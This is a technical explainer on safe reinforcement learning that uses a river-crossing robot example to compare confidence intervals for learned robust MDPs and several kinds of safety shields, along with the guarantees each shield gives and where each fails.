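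| Trips through the ford | Crashes | Interval for the ford | Worst case of ford then detour | At most 0.09? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | [0.0073, 0.1178] | 0.1266 | no |
| 1,000 | 40 | [0.0261, 0.0582] | 0.0676 | yes |

The observed frequency is 0.04 in both rows. Ten times as much data makes the interval about 3.5 times narrower, and this alone brings the route below the threshold.

The choice of interval can matter as much as extra data. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler interval, which extends √(ln(2/τ)/(2n)) to either side of the observed frequency. It does not account for frequencies near 0 or 1 varying less than those near 0.5. After 1,000 trips, its upper end for the ford is 0.0904, and ford then detour has a worst case of 0.0995, above the threshold. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson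 intervals because they are typically tighter than Hoeffding's.

Another common choice, the Wilson interval, is narrower still but can contain the true value less often than its confidence level implies, especially near 0 and 1, where crash probabilities tend to lie. For this reason, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which estimates how often an agent's sensors err, uses Clopper-Pearson and accepts a more restrictive shield. A corrected version of the Wilson interval performed almost identically to Clopper-Pearson in the experiments of *What Are the Odds?* (2024).

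### Stopping when the interval looks good

The guarantee for each interval in the table applies only if the sample size is fixed in advance. If the engineers compute an interval after 100 trips, find it too wide, and continue to 1,000, they have two chances to be wrong. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) report that most earlier methods that alternate between sampling and checking use the full allowed error probability again at every check, which invalidates their proofs. The paper also shows that for the usual intervals, including Clopper-Pearson, some true probabilities are certain to fall outside the current interval at some point if sampling never stops.

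Engineers who plan both checks beforehand can halve the allowance for each, which raises the upper end of the ford's interval after 1,000 trips from 0.0582 to 0.0600. For an open-ended series of checks, Kueffner and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once, so engineers can stop at any time. In their own evaluation, the resulting tool needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

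### Transitions that never occurred

Suppose the robot takes the detour n times without crashing. If the true crash probability were q, this would happen with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this probability equal to τ/2 and solving for q gives the upper end of the interval, 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n). After 505 clean trips the upper end is 0.01, the value the engineers have been using, and after 5,000 it is about 0.001. It never reaches 0, so no number of clean trips proves that a crash is impossible.

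A bound of 0.001 on the crash probability may be good enough for a single trip, but it is useless for a robot that patrols forever. Any crash probability above 0 per round makes an eventual crash certain, so the worst-case probability of crashing stays at 1. Kueffner and colleagues point out that PAC guarantees for reaching a state over an unlimited time are impossible in general without further assumptions.

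One remedy is to assume that the graph of possible transitions is known (the Constant-Support Assumption). Transitions outside the graph then have probability 0 and use up none of the allowance. Schnitzer and colleagues note that if a transition in the graph has a lower bound of 0, one may replace the 0 with a sufficiently small positive number so that the adversary can't remove the transition.

If the graph is unknown, engineers can instead assume that every possible transition has probability at least p_min. They add up the lower ends of the probability intervals for all the next states they have observed. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another transition, so they can rule out unobserved transitions, within the error allowance.

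With p_min = 0.01, the 505 clean trips on the detour imply that a crash there is impossible, rather than that its probability is at most 0.01. Yet the engineers' best estimate of that probability was 0.005. If that is the true value, the assumption is false, and 505 trips would still pass without a crash about 8 per cent of the time. The learned RMDP would then contain no crash on the detour. A p_min chosen for convenience can therefore remove the rare accidents that the safety specification is about, as can a wrong graph, and neither mistake can be detected from the data.

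### Smaller sets from Bayesian statistics

A set that contains the true P with high confidence is sufficient for a guarantee, but it may be larger than necessary. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, make this objection for the usual aim in RMDPs, a policy with a high guaranteed return. They consider L1 balls whose radius comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

√( (2/n) ln(SA·2^S/δ) ),

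where S and A are here the numbers of states and actions and n is the number of samples for the state and action in question. Because of the term 2^S, the number of samples needed for each state and action grows in proportion to S, and the whole dataset has to grow about quadratically with the number of states.

Their deeper complaint is that a confidence region guarantees more than an engineer needs to deploy one policy. If the region contains the true distribution, the worst case over it is a valid bound for every policy and every list of values the next states might have. The engineer needs a valid bound only for the values of the next states under the deployed policy.

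Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, had proposed a method that exploits this gap, called RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"). It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over transition functions that expresses what the engineers believe before seeing data. Combined with the data, the prior yields a posterior, from which a program draws samples. RSVF then proceeds as follows:

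1. Take a first guess at the list of next-state values.
2. For each state and action, use the samples to find a bound that the expected next value meets with posterior probability 1 − δ/(SA).
3. Choose the centre and radius of the smallest L1 ball whose worst case is at least as pessimistic as this bound, for every list of values collected so far.
4. Solve the RMDP with these balls. If they are not pessimistic enough for the new values, add those values to the collection and return to step 2.

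The loop may not terminate. If it doesn't, the program uses an ordinary Bayesian set, called BCI, for the remaining states and actions. BCI is the smallest L1 ball around the posterior mean that contains the true distribution with posterior probability 1 − δ/(SA).

When the RSVF argument is applied to risk instead of return, the set for the ford needs only one member. With a uniform prior over crash probabilities and 40 crashes in 1,000 trips, the posterior probability that the ford's crash probability is at most 0.0561 is 0.9875, which leaves the allowed 0.0125 for higher values. Since a crash is always the worse outcome, the distribution that assigns 0.0561 to a crash is enough. This distribution is almost certainly not the true one, but it very likely overstates the risk.

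In early experiments, the smaller sets gave better bounds. Petrik and Russell tested an action with five possible next states on 200 simulated datasets, at 95 per cent confidence. The lower bound on the return from the Hoeffding and BCI sets never exceeded the true return, while the RSVF bound did so about 5 per cent of the time, as intended. On a full MDP modelling an invasive species, Russel and Petrik obtained bounds almost twice as tight with RSVF as with BCI. The RSVF bound never exceeded the true return there, so it was still too cautious. They attribute this to the union bound, the approximate construction of the balls and rectangularity.

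The Bayesian guarantee differs in meaning from the Clopper-Pearson guarantee, which is frequentist. A frequentist guarantee treats P as fixed and the data as random, so if engineers repeated the sampling many times, at least 95 per cent of the resulting RMDPs would contain P, whatever P is. Under a Bayesian guarantee, P is random, and the bound is correct with probability 0.95 given the observed data and the prior. Engineers usually want to know how far to trust the data they have, which the Bayesian guarantee addresses only if they accept the prior. If the prior made river crossings nearly harmless, for example, the bound on the ford's risk would stay low until the data included enough crashes to outweigh the prior.

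For secure sets of policies, the more important difference is which policies the guarantee covers. The RSVF theorem covers only the policy that the algorithm returns, but a learning agent needs a guarantee for every policy it might try. Changing the policy can change which next state is the most dangerous, and a ball fitted to the returned policy can then understate the risk. A secure set therefore needs the breadth that Petrik and Russell regard as waste. Bayesian methods can still provide such a guarantee, since Petrik and Russell's theorem for BCI covers all policies at once.

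Knowing how probabilities depend on each other can also shrink the set, without requiring a prior or giving up this breadth. In the earlier example where the water level governs both ways over the river, the ford is always six times as dangerous as the bridge. The ford's interval of [0.0261, 0.0582] therefore gives the bridge an interval of [0.0044, 0.0097], even if the robot has never crossed it. Schnitzer and colleagues apply this idea to models in which known formulas link the transition probabilities to a few unknown parameters. They keep only the parameter values that are consistent with all the intervals. The resulting set is usually non-rectangular, so they enclose it in larger sets that make the problem easier to solve. The guarantee still holds after this step, but it now depends on the formulas being right.

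### What the confidence covers

The crossing now has two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The threshold p = 0.09 limits how often the robot crashes, while the confidence of 0.95 concerns the random data from which the engineers built the RMDP. With probability at least 0.95 over the data, every policy whose worst-case crash probability on the learned RMDP is at most 0.09 also crashes with probability at most 0.09 in the true environment.

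The two risks behave differently over many runs. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, 1,000 runs of such a policy lead to at most 90 crashes on average. If an interval misses the true probability, the same error affects every run, and the number of crashes can be far higher. Averaged over all the datasets the engineers might have collected, the crash probability of a single run is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.09, or about 0.136. To reduce the risk that an interval misses, engineers have to choose a smaller δ and accept wider intervals for the same data. Lowering p doesn't reduce this risk, and neither does collecting more data, which only narrows the intervals at the chosen confidence level.

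The 0.95 confidence also depends on the samples coming from the environment where the robot will operate. This is hard to ensure because collecting them is dangerous, and the 1,000 trips through the ford include 40 crashes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample from a simulator for this step. For a real robot, the 0.95 would then apply to the simulated river, and the calculation does not measure how closely that river resembles the real one. The same problem arises if the engineers record the trips in a dry summer and deploy the robot in spring.

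Engineers can enlarge the set to allow for such differences. Mazumdar, Hou and Wisniewski (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, use a ball around a nominal distribution and compute the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state before the goal. They take the radius as given instead of deriving it from samples. Such a radius can cover a flood that is absent from the data, but it has no confidence level, so engineers must judge whether it is adequate. When new data keep arriving, the method in Suilen's *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2025) updates the intervals after a change.

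## What makes a set of policies secure

The engineers can check any single policy for the crossing against the learned RMDP. But a learning robot runs through thousands of policies, too many to check one by one, so the engineers need a set of policies they can approve all at once.

### Definition

A set Π of policies is secure if

w(π) ≤ p for every policy π in Π,

where w(π) is the worst-case probability of the bad event over the transition functions in 𝒫, and p is the threshold. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a stronger adversary, who may pick a new distribution from the uncertainty sets after every history. A set that is secure against this adversary is also secure against one who fixes P at the start.

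"Secure set" is not a standard term. Most papers use terms such as "safe policies", a "permissive policy" or "the policies allowed by a shield". The closest published definition is in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015). There, a "multi-strategy" gives each state a set of allowed actions, and it is sound if every policy that keeps to these actions meets the specification against every strategy of the environment. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) defines a shield as a strategy, typically nondeterministic, that ensures safety, and equates it with what game theorists call a winning strategy.

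The condition applies to each policy separately, so every subset of a secure set is secure, and so is the union of two secure sets. The largest secure set therefore consists of all policies with w(π) ≤ p. Keeping an agent inside this set is harder than defining it, because a policy's risk depends on what the agent would do in every situation it might meet, and a single run shows only what it does in a few of them.

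### Robust policies, safe states and safe actions

Robust value iteration gave the engineers one policy, bridge then detour, with a worst-case crash probability of 0.0199. That policy alone forms a secure set, which is safe but leaves the robot nothing to learn.

Whether a set of policies is secure depends on every policy in it, whereas whether a state is safe depends only on the best policy from there. Goodall and colleagues define the ε-safe set as the states from which at least one policy keeps the probability of a violation at or below ε. If ε = 0.09 and the engineers use worst-case probabilities, both s0 and s1 belong to this set, because the robot can still take the bridge and the detour. Yet the one unsafe route, ford then cut, also passes through only these two states before the robot crashes or reaches the goal.

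Using only actions from safe policies does not guarantee safety either, because the ford and the cut each occur in a safe policy and the robot can still combine them.

### Why engineers want a set

With a secure set, safety doesn't depend on how the agent learns. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) stress in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that their guarantee holds however fast or slowly the learning algorithm converges. The guarantee covers everything the algorithm might try, so engineers don't have to analyse the algorithm itself, which may be a large neural network.

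The agent's task can also change. The reward function does not appear in w(π), so the old proof still holds if the engineers stop rewarding speed and start rewarding low battery use. Dräger and colleagues were concerned with a different change, in which an action becomes unavailable while the system is running. If the bridge closes for repairs, a robot that has only the policy "bridge then detour" is stuck, while one whose secure set also includes "ford then detour" can switch to that.

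The robot has to make such changes between runs. Suppose it starts with the policy "ford then detour" and switches to "bridge then cut" when it reaches s1. Both policies belong to a secure set, but the robot ends up taking the ford and then the cut, which neither policy does. An algorithm that updates its policy during a run therefore needs a check on each step.

### From permissive controllers to shields

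Dräger and colleagues trace permissive strategies back to work on games without chance, which compared strategies only by the actions they allowed. Bouyer and colleagues later studied penalties for blocked actions. Dräger and colleagues extended the idea to turn-based stochastic games, the kind of game to which an RMDP reduces. They assign each action a penalty, which a multi-strategy incurs if it blocks the action, and measure permissiveness by the total penalty. This total is either a sum over all states or an expected sum, which gives less weight to states the agent is unlikely to reach.

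In the crossing, the set of all four actions is not sound at p = 0.09, but blocking either the ford or the cut makes it sound. If every blocked action carries a penalty of 1, the two options tie. Engineers who value the ford more can set a higher penalty for blocking it, which makes blocking the cut the best choice.

Randomisation can lower the penalty further. Suppose the robot may choose freely between the ford and the bridge, and a random draw at s1 allows the cut with probability 0.36 and otherwise leaves only the detour. In the worst case, the robot takes the cut whenever it is allowed, and its risk at s1 is 0.36 × 0.07 + 0.64 × 0.01 = 0.0316. If it came by the ford, its total risk is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.0316, or about 0.0897, just under the threshold. The expected penalty falls from 1 to 0.64. Dräger and colleagues prove that randomised multi-strategies can be strictly more permissive than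 deterministic ones. They also prove that deciding whether a sound multi-strategy exists with a penalty below a given limit is NP-hard, with or without randomisation.

Wen and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning to this line of work with a method that starts from a nondeterministic strategy known to be correct and lets the agent learn the optimal behaviour within it. Junges and colleagues did something similar for stochastic environments. Separately, Bloem and colleagues had proposed attaching a "shield" to a system to enforce safety properties while it runs.

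Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning. Their shield can act before the agent, giving it a list of safe actions at each step, or after the agent, replacing an action only if it is unsafe. They require the shield to satisfy "correctness" and "minimum interference". Correctness corresponds to soundness, which means that every policy the shield allows is safe. Minimum interference is the highest degree of permissiveness, at which the shield allows every safe policy.

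### When the bad event must never happen

Classical shields have both properties because their threshold is p = 0. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The shield has to keep the car out of every state from which it might be unable to avoid the cliff, because by the last metre the car can no longer stop.

Goodall and colleagues give a procedure for finding the states that remain, which extends directly to RMDPs:

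1. Start with all states that are not bad.
2. Remove each state in which every action can lead out of the remaining set under at least one P in 𝒫.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes, and call the remaining set W.

In each state of W, the shield allows the actions that stay in W under every P. Suppose the initial state belongs to W.

This list is sound because a policy that uses only listed actions never leaves W, whatever the adversary does, and W contains no bad state. The policy also never runs out of actions, because step 2 removes any state with an empty list.

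The list is also as permissive as possible, because no safe policy can use an action that is not on it. Suppose a policy can at some point take an unlisted action. The adversary can then push the process out of W with positive probability. Every state outside W is either bad or left the set in some round. If it left, then for each of its actions the adversary can choose a distribution that may lead to a bad state or to one that left earlier. By doing this at every step, the adversary reaches a bad state within finitely many steps with positive probability, so the policy is unsafe.

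Both arguments use the fact that a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if every term is zero. The probability of a bad event is a sum over possible runs, so when the threshold is zero, a policy's caution in one place can't offset a risk in another. Each action is either harmless or forbidden, and the shield needs no memory.

However, the shield rules out actions with a tiny risk as well as those with a large one. All four actions in the crossing can lead to a crash under some P, so the procedure removes both s0 and s1, and no policy is safe. One reason Jansen and colleagues give for moving to probabilistic shields is that a policy that meets the strict requirement may not exist.

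### When a small probability is acceptable

With the threshold back at p = 0.09, "ford then detour" (0.0694) and "bridge then cut" (0.0793) are both safe. A list of allowed actions per state that permits both policies must contain the ford and the bridge in s0, and the detour and the cut in s1. It therefore also permits "ford then cut" (0.1258), which is unsafe. So no list of this kind can permit every safe policy without also permitting an unsafe one.

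The δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues is a list of this kind. It computes the lowest achievable risk after each action and blocks an action if δ times its risk exceeds the risk of the safest action in that state. Here are the results for the crossing with worst-case probabilities:

| δ | Actions that the shield blocks | Worst case of the riskiest allowed policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 0.1258 |
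| 0.2 | cut | 0.0694 |
| 0.3 | ford, cut | 0.0199 |

Setting δ to 0.2 happens to give a secure set, but nothing in the rule connects δ to the threshold of 0.09. Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such shields guarantee no safety bound.

A shield that remembers how the robot arrived solves the problem for these routes. If it allows the cut only when the robot has come by the bridge, it allows the three safe routes and blocks the fourth.

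### Shields that depend on the history

Heck and colleagues build a general framework on this idea, for MDPs with known probabilities. A history in their sense records the states, the actions and also the "choices", the probability distributions from which the agent drew its actions. A shield is a function that takes a history and a proposed choice and returns the choice to execute. The shield allows a policy if it never changes any of the policy's choices, and these policies form its allowed set. They define two guarantees:

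- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent proposes, the policy that results after the shield's changes is safe.
- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield allows every safe policy.

Strong safety implies soundness, because an allowed policy comes out of the shield unchanged. It also covers policies that the shield has to correct.

Not every set of policies can be the allowed set of a shield. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that allows every policy in a set Π also allows every policy in what they call the history mixing of Π. A policy π, which may lie outside Π, belongs to the history mixing if, for every history π can produce, some policy in Π makes the same choices along that history. The matching policy can differ between histories. The shield's output depends only on the history and the proposed choice, and on any one run of π these are the same as they would be for some member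 of Π, so the shield does not intervene.

None of the three safe routes takes the ford and then the cut, so "ford then cut" is not in their history mixing. A shield with memory can therefore block it.

Heck and colleagues also prove a converse. If a set of policies is closed under history mixing and always leaves the agent free to switch to the safest actions, then some shield allows exactly the policies in that set. Finding a safe and permissive shield therefore amounts to finding a large secure set that is closed under history mixing.

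### The impossibility theorem

Heck and colleagues use a small MDP to show that the set of all safe policies can fail this closure condition. The process moves from its initial state to a "left" or a "right" state, each with probability 0.5. In either state the agent can wait, which is harmless, or jump, which always leads to the bad state. The threshold is 0.5.

| Policy | Probability of the bad event | Safe? |
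|---|---|---|
| jump on the left, wait on the right | 0.5 | yes |
| wait on the left, jump on the right | 0.5 | yes |
| jump on both sides | 1 | no |

A strongly permissive shield allows both the policy that jumps only on the left and the policy that jumps only on the right, so it leaves a jump unchanged whether the process has gone left or right. An agent that jumps on both sides produces no other histories, so the shield never intervenes and the agent reaches the bad state with probability 1. Therefore, no shield for this MDP is both strongly safe and strongly permissive.

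The theorem holds for every threshold p strictly between 0 and 1. To see this, let x be the smaller of p/2 and (1 − p)/2. Suppose the first step leads left and right with probability x each, directly to the bad state with probability p − x, and otherwise to a harmless end. Jumping on one side then gives a total risk of exactly p, jumping on both gives p + x, and the same proof applies. An MDP is an RMDP whose uncertainty sets have one member each, so the theorem also applies to RMDPs.

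Memory doesn't help the shield here. Whether a jump on the left is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done on the right, and the past doesn't contain that information.

The crossing has the same problem once the robot may toss a fair coin to choose between the ford and the bridge. If it takes the cut after the ford and the detour after the bridge, its worst-case crash probability is the average of 0.1258 and 0.0199, about 0.073. If it takes the detour after the ford and the cut after the bridge, the probability is about 0.074. A strongly permissive shield has to allow both policies, so it also allows the robot to toss the coin and take the cut either way. That policy's worst-case crash probability is about 0.103, which is above the threshold.

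Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get around the theorem by making the agent declare in advance how much of its violation budget it assigns to each possible next state. This gives the shield the information that a history lacks.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Without such declarations, a shield must make an assumption about the branches the current run did not take. Heck and colleagues work out the two extreme assumptions.

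The optimistic shield is computed as if the agent would behave as safely as possible on every other branch. It tracks the incurred risk,

Σ Pr(history so far) × (lowest achievable risk after the choice − lowest achievable risk before it),

where the sum runs over the steps of the current run, including the proposed one. The shield leaves a choice unchanged as long as this sum is at most p minus the lowest achievable risk from the initial state. Otherwise it restricts the choice to the safest actions.

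The pessimistic shield is computed as if the agent would behave as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It tracks the incurred safety,

Σ Pr(history so far) × (highest possible risk before the choice − highest possible risk after it),

and leaves a choice unchanged only if this sum is at least the highest possible risk from the initial state minus p.

Both formulas need a single transition function. In the crossing, the engineers can again use the upper end of every interval.

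| Policy | Worst-case crash probability | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge, then detour | 0.0199 | allows | allows |
| bridge, then cut | 0.0793 | allows | allows |
| ford, then detour | 0.0694 | allows | blocks |
| ford, then cut | 0.1258 | blocks | blocks |
| coin toss, then cut | 0.1026 | allows | blocks |

The optimistic shield permits an incurred risk of 0.09 − 0.0199 = 0.0701. Taking the ford uses 0.0495 of this, and a cut afterwards would exceed the limit by adding 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.0564. Tossing a coin between the ford and the bridge uses only about 0.025. The cut then adds about 0.028 if the robot took the ford or 0.030 if it took the bridge, so the incurred risk stays below 0.0701 on each run. But the true risk of the policy includes both branches, which the shield never adds together.

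The pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of 0.1258 − 0.09 = 0.0358. Taking the bridge lowers the highest possible risk by 0.0465, which meets the requirement, so the shield then allows any action. Taking the ford does not lower that risk, so the shield blocks the ford immediately, even for a robot that would have taken the detour.

Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield is strongly permissive but only weakly safe. Weak safety means that at every point of a run, some safe policy would have made the same choices so far. Even so, with a hundred equally likely branches and p = 0.01, the optimistic shield would let the agent jump in all of them, making the bad event certain. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe, so its allowed set is secure, while that of the optimistic shield may not be. But it is only weakly permissive, meaning that it changes a choice only if some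 unsafe policy would have made the same choices up to that point. At p = 0 both shields coincide with the classical one.

### Saturated shields

Between these extremes are saturated shields. Heck and colleagues call a strongly safe shield saturated if no other strongly safe shield allows all the same policies and at least one more. In the MDP with two branches, engineers can pick any number q between 0 and 1 and let the agent jump with probability at most q on the left and at most 1 − q on the right. The risk is then at most 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5. Every q gives a saturated shield, and none of these shields allows everything that another allows, so the engineers have to decide where the agent may take its risks.

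A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every threshold that at least one policy can meet. The general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no method for building one, so Heck and colleagues approximate one from data. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of histories and proposed choices. For each entry, they compute the highest risk of any policy the shield would allow with that entry added, and they add the entry if this risk is at most p. For an RMDP, this check would have to use the worst case over 𝒫.

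Every shield built in this way is strongly safe, and it agrees with some saturated shield on all entries of the log. But the shield depends on the order of those entries. If a jump on the left comes first in the example, it uses up the whole threshold, and the shield will never allow a jump on the right.

An online version starts without a log and adds what the agent proposed to the shield after each episode. It must not add entries during an episode. If it did, runs that start from the same shield and can go left or right would each admit the jump on whichever side the run took. Each extended shield would be safe, but an agent that jumps on both sides would be certain to reach the bad state.

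### Experiments with the new shields

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on models of a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery grids. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states, and each was combined with three agents (a greedy one that ignores safety, a timid one and a random one) and three thresholds. The transition probabilities were known exactly, and the agents had fixed policies, so the experiments do not test learning behind a shield. The table gives the share of the greedy agent's choices that each shield left unchanged at a threshold of 0.2. The "additive" shield is a variant of the δ-shield that uses differences in risk instead of ratios.

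| Model | Risk without shield | Classical | Additive | Online | Offline (from a log) | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0.125 | 2% | 74% | 94% | 97% | 74% |
| power management | 0.479 | 77% | 100%, unsafe | 87% | 91% | 92% |
| small drone grid | 0.240 | 21% | 100%, unsafe | 54% | 66% | 24% |
| large drone grid | 0.912 | 16% | 92% | 73% | 74% | 16% |

The greedy agent in the corridor already met the threshold without a shield, yet the classical shield changed 98 per cent of its choices. The additive shield exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations of model, agent and threshold. In the worst of these, the shield blocked nothing, so the risk was 0.479 against a threshold of 0.01. In the combinations where it did not exceed the threshold, it sometimes allowed more than the new shields, as on the large drone grid.

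The optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive one in these models, and the pessimistic shield was hardly more permissive than the classical one. The gains came from the shields that Heck and colleagues built from the agent's own behaviour, but these gains were uneven. For the random agent on the small drone grid, the offline shield left 72 per cent of choices unchanged, the same as the classical shield, even with a log of one million steps. This is probably because a random agent seldom repeats a long history, so entries from the log rarely apply again.

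Heck and colleagues build memoryless shields from the same logs, and these avoid this difficulty because an action allowed in a state is available on every later visit. For the random agent in the power-management model at a threshold of 0.2, the memoryless shield left every choice unchanged, while the offline shield left 84 per cent unchanged. But in the corridor and on the large drone grid, the memoryless shield never allowed more than the offline shield, and for the greedy agent it often allowed far less.

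## Computing a secure set by restricting actions

A memoryless shield stores one list of allowed actions for each state, regardless of how the agent reached that state. Engineers can compute these lists directly from an RMDP. To do so, they need a way to check whether given lists are secure.

Robust value iteration can perform this check by maximising over the allowed actions instead of minimising over all actions, as if the agent and the adversary were both trying to cause a crash. This gives the highest crash probability of any policy that keeps to the lists. The lists are secure if this probability is at most p from the initial state. The check also covers randomised and history-dependent policies, because some deterministic memoryless policy always attains the maximum.

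In the crossing, there are nine ways to leave the robot at least one action in each state, and five of them are secure. Of those five, the two largest are the one that blocks only the ford and the one that blocks only the cut.

### The δ-shield

The δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues fills the lists without this check. It blocks an action if δ times its risk exceeds the risk of the safest action in that state. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. The rule compares risks because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit would block them all. Engineers can change δ while the agent is running. Jansen and colleagues lower it when the agent stops making progress and reset it afterwards.

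The rule gives no overall safety bound because it computes the risk of each action as if the agent would behave as safely as possible afterwards, but the agent doesn't have to. Suppose a robot has to pass ten patches of loose ground and then a final stretch where it crashes with probability 0.05 whatever it does. It can walk around each patch safely or cross it and crash with probability 0.04. Crossing one patch and avoiding the rest has a risk of 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.088. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the crossing because half of 0.088 is less than 0.05, the lowest achievable risk. The same calculation applies at every patch, so the shield allows the robot to cross all ten, which gives a crash probability of 1 − 0.96¹⁰ × 0.95, or about 0.37.

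Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation likely. Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the δ-shield is not even weakly safe. The δ-shield can also be too strict, because it blocks every risky action in a state where the safest action has no risk. Heck and colleagues' four test models all have a risk-free policy, and the δ-shield allowed no risky choice in them for any value of δ.

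The early experiments tested whether shielding helped the agent, not whether a safety bound held. Jansen and colleagues gave a Pac-Man agent a shield that looked ten steps ahead, partly because the probability of a violation over unlimited time is often 1. In 300 training episodes on a small board with one ghost, the agent won 84 per cent of games with the shield and 4 per cent without it. With three ghosts, it won 7 per cent with the shield and 1 per cent without it, and with four it never won. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the agent.

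Jansen and colleagues also describe a stricter rule. It evaluates each action as if the agent would make the worst possible choices afterwards, and allows the action only if the result is at most a limit λ. With λ = 0.09 and worst-case probabilities, the ford gets 0.1258 because the cut may follow it, and the bridge gets 0.0793, so the rule blocks only the ford. They warn that the rule can leave a state with no allowed actions and may restrict the agent too much.

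### Removing actions from an interval MDP

An interval MDP is an RMDP whose uncertainty sets are intervals. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, apply a similar rule to the product of such a model with the automaton for the safety formula, but recompute the risks after every removal:

1. Allow every action in every state. Set x to 1 in the states that mark a violation and to 0 elsewhere.
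2. For each state and allowed action, compute the highest expected value of x in the next state that the intervals permit.
3. Remove every action whose value is p or more. If this would empty a state's list, keep the action with the lowest value.
4. If step 3 removed anything, reset x to its starting values. Otherwise set x(s) to the highest value of any action still allowed in s.
5. Return to step 2 until the lists stay the same and x changes by less than a small tolerance.

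On the crossing, with p = 0.09, the algorithm computes these values:

| Sweep | ford | bridge | cut | detour | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | none |
| 2 | 0.1258 | 0.0793 | 0.07 | 0.01 | ford |
| 3, after the reset | – | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | none |
| 4 | – | 0.0793 | 0.07 | 0.01 | none |

A fifth sweep changes nothing. The robot must take the bridge and may then choose freely between the cut and the detour, with a worst-case crash probability of at most 0.0793.

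Reed and Lahijanian prove that from every state whose final value is below p, every policy that uses only the listed actions has a violation probability below p against every adversary. States with a higher value also keep an action but have no such guarantee, so engineers have to check the value of the initial state. The stopping rule in step 5 is as unreliable here as in ordinary value iteration.

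The paper's running-time bound contains the factorial of the number of actions. But every restart removes at least one action from some state, so there can't be more restarts than state-action pairs.

### In what sense the lists are maximal

Reed and Lahijanian claim that their shield retains the maximal set of safe policies because the algorithm removes no potentially safe action. If the maximal set means every safe policy, the crossing is a counterexample. Taking the ford and then the detour is safe, with a worst-case crash probability of 0.0694, but the shield blocks it. The shield also blocks safe policies that use the ford only occasionally. For example, a robot could take the ford in one run out of five and the bridge in the others, always followed by the cut. Its worst-case crash probability would be 0.2 × 0.1258 + 0.8 × 0.0793, or about 0.0886.

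On a weaker reading, the lists are maximal if no action can be restored without admitting an unsafe policy. The algorithm's result for the crossing is maximal in this sense, because restoring the ford would permit ford then cut. Blocking the cut instead also gives maximal lists, which allow ford then detour but exclude bridge then cut. The algorithm removes the ford because the ford's value includes the danger of a later cut, whereas the cut's own value stays below the threshold.

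Even the weaker reading can fail. Suppose the cut now leads onto a ledge, and the cut and the ledge each have a worst-case crash probability of 0.05. In the first sweep, every value is below 0.09. In the second, the ford reaches 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 0.107 and the cut reaches 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, so the algorithm removes both. With the cut gone, only the detour can follow the ford, so the ford's risk drops back to 0.0694. Restoring the ford would be safe, but the algorithm never restores an action. Engineers can fix this by putting removed actions back one at a time and keeping each one that leaves the lists secure.

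The algorithm also excludes safe policies because it applies the threshold in every state, although the safety specification concerns only the initial state. Suppose a gust pushes the robot onto a side path with probability 0.01, and a shortcut there causes a crash with probability 0.5. Allowing the shortcut adds at most 0.005 to the probability that a run ends in a crash. The algorithm still removes it because 0.5 exceeds the threshold of 0.09.

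*Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) instead looks for the secure lists with the largest total number of allowed actions. No action can be added to such a list without making it insecure, since a larger secure list would have a higher total. But every action counts equally, so blocking the ford scores the same as blocking the cut, as it did with the equal penalties of Dräger and colleagues.

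### Continuous states

Reed and Lahijanian developed their algorithm for systems with continuous states and unknown dynamics. They divide the state space into regions and treat each region as one state. They use samples to learn how each action moves the system, with a Gaussian process (a regression method that also estimates the error in its predictions) combined with a neural network. The transition intervals allow for noise, regression error and the differences between states in the same region. The guarantee then applies to the real system if the noise is bounded and the unknown dynamics are smooth enough for the error bounds to hold.

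Reed and Lahijanian's 2024 experiments used p = 0.05. In a two-dimensional system, they simulated one million random starting points for 1,000 steps each and saw no violations. In one variant, an agent had to travel back and forth between a wet reward zone and a charging station without reaching the station wet. The agent could still do this under the shield. This shows only that the shield left enough actions for this task, though Reed and Lahijanian take it as a sign that the shield contains the maximal set of safe policies.

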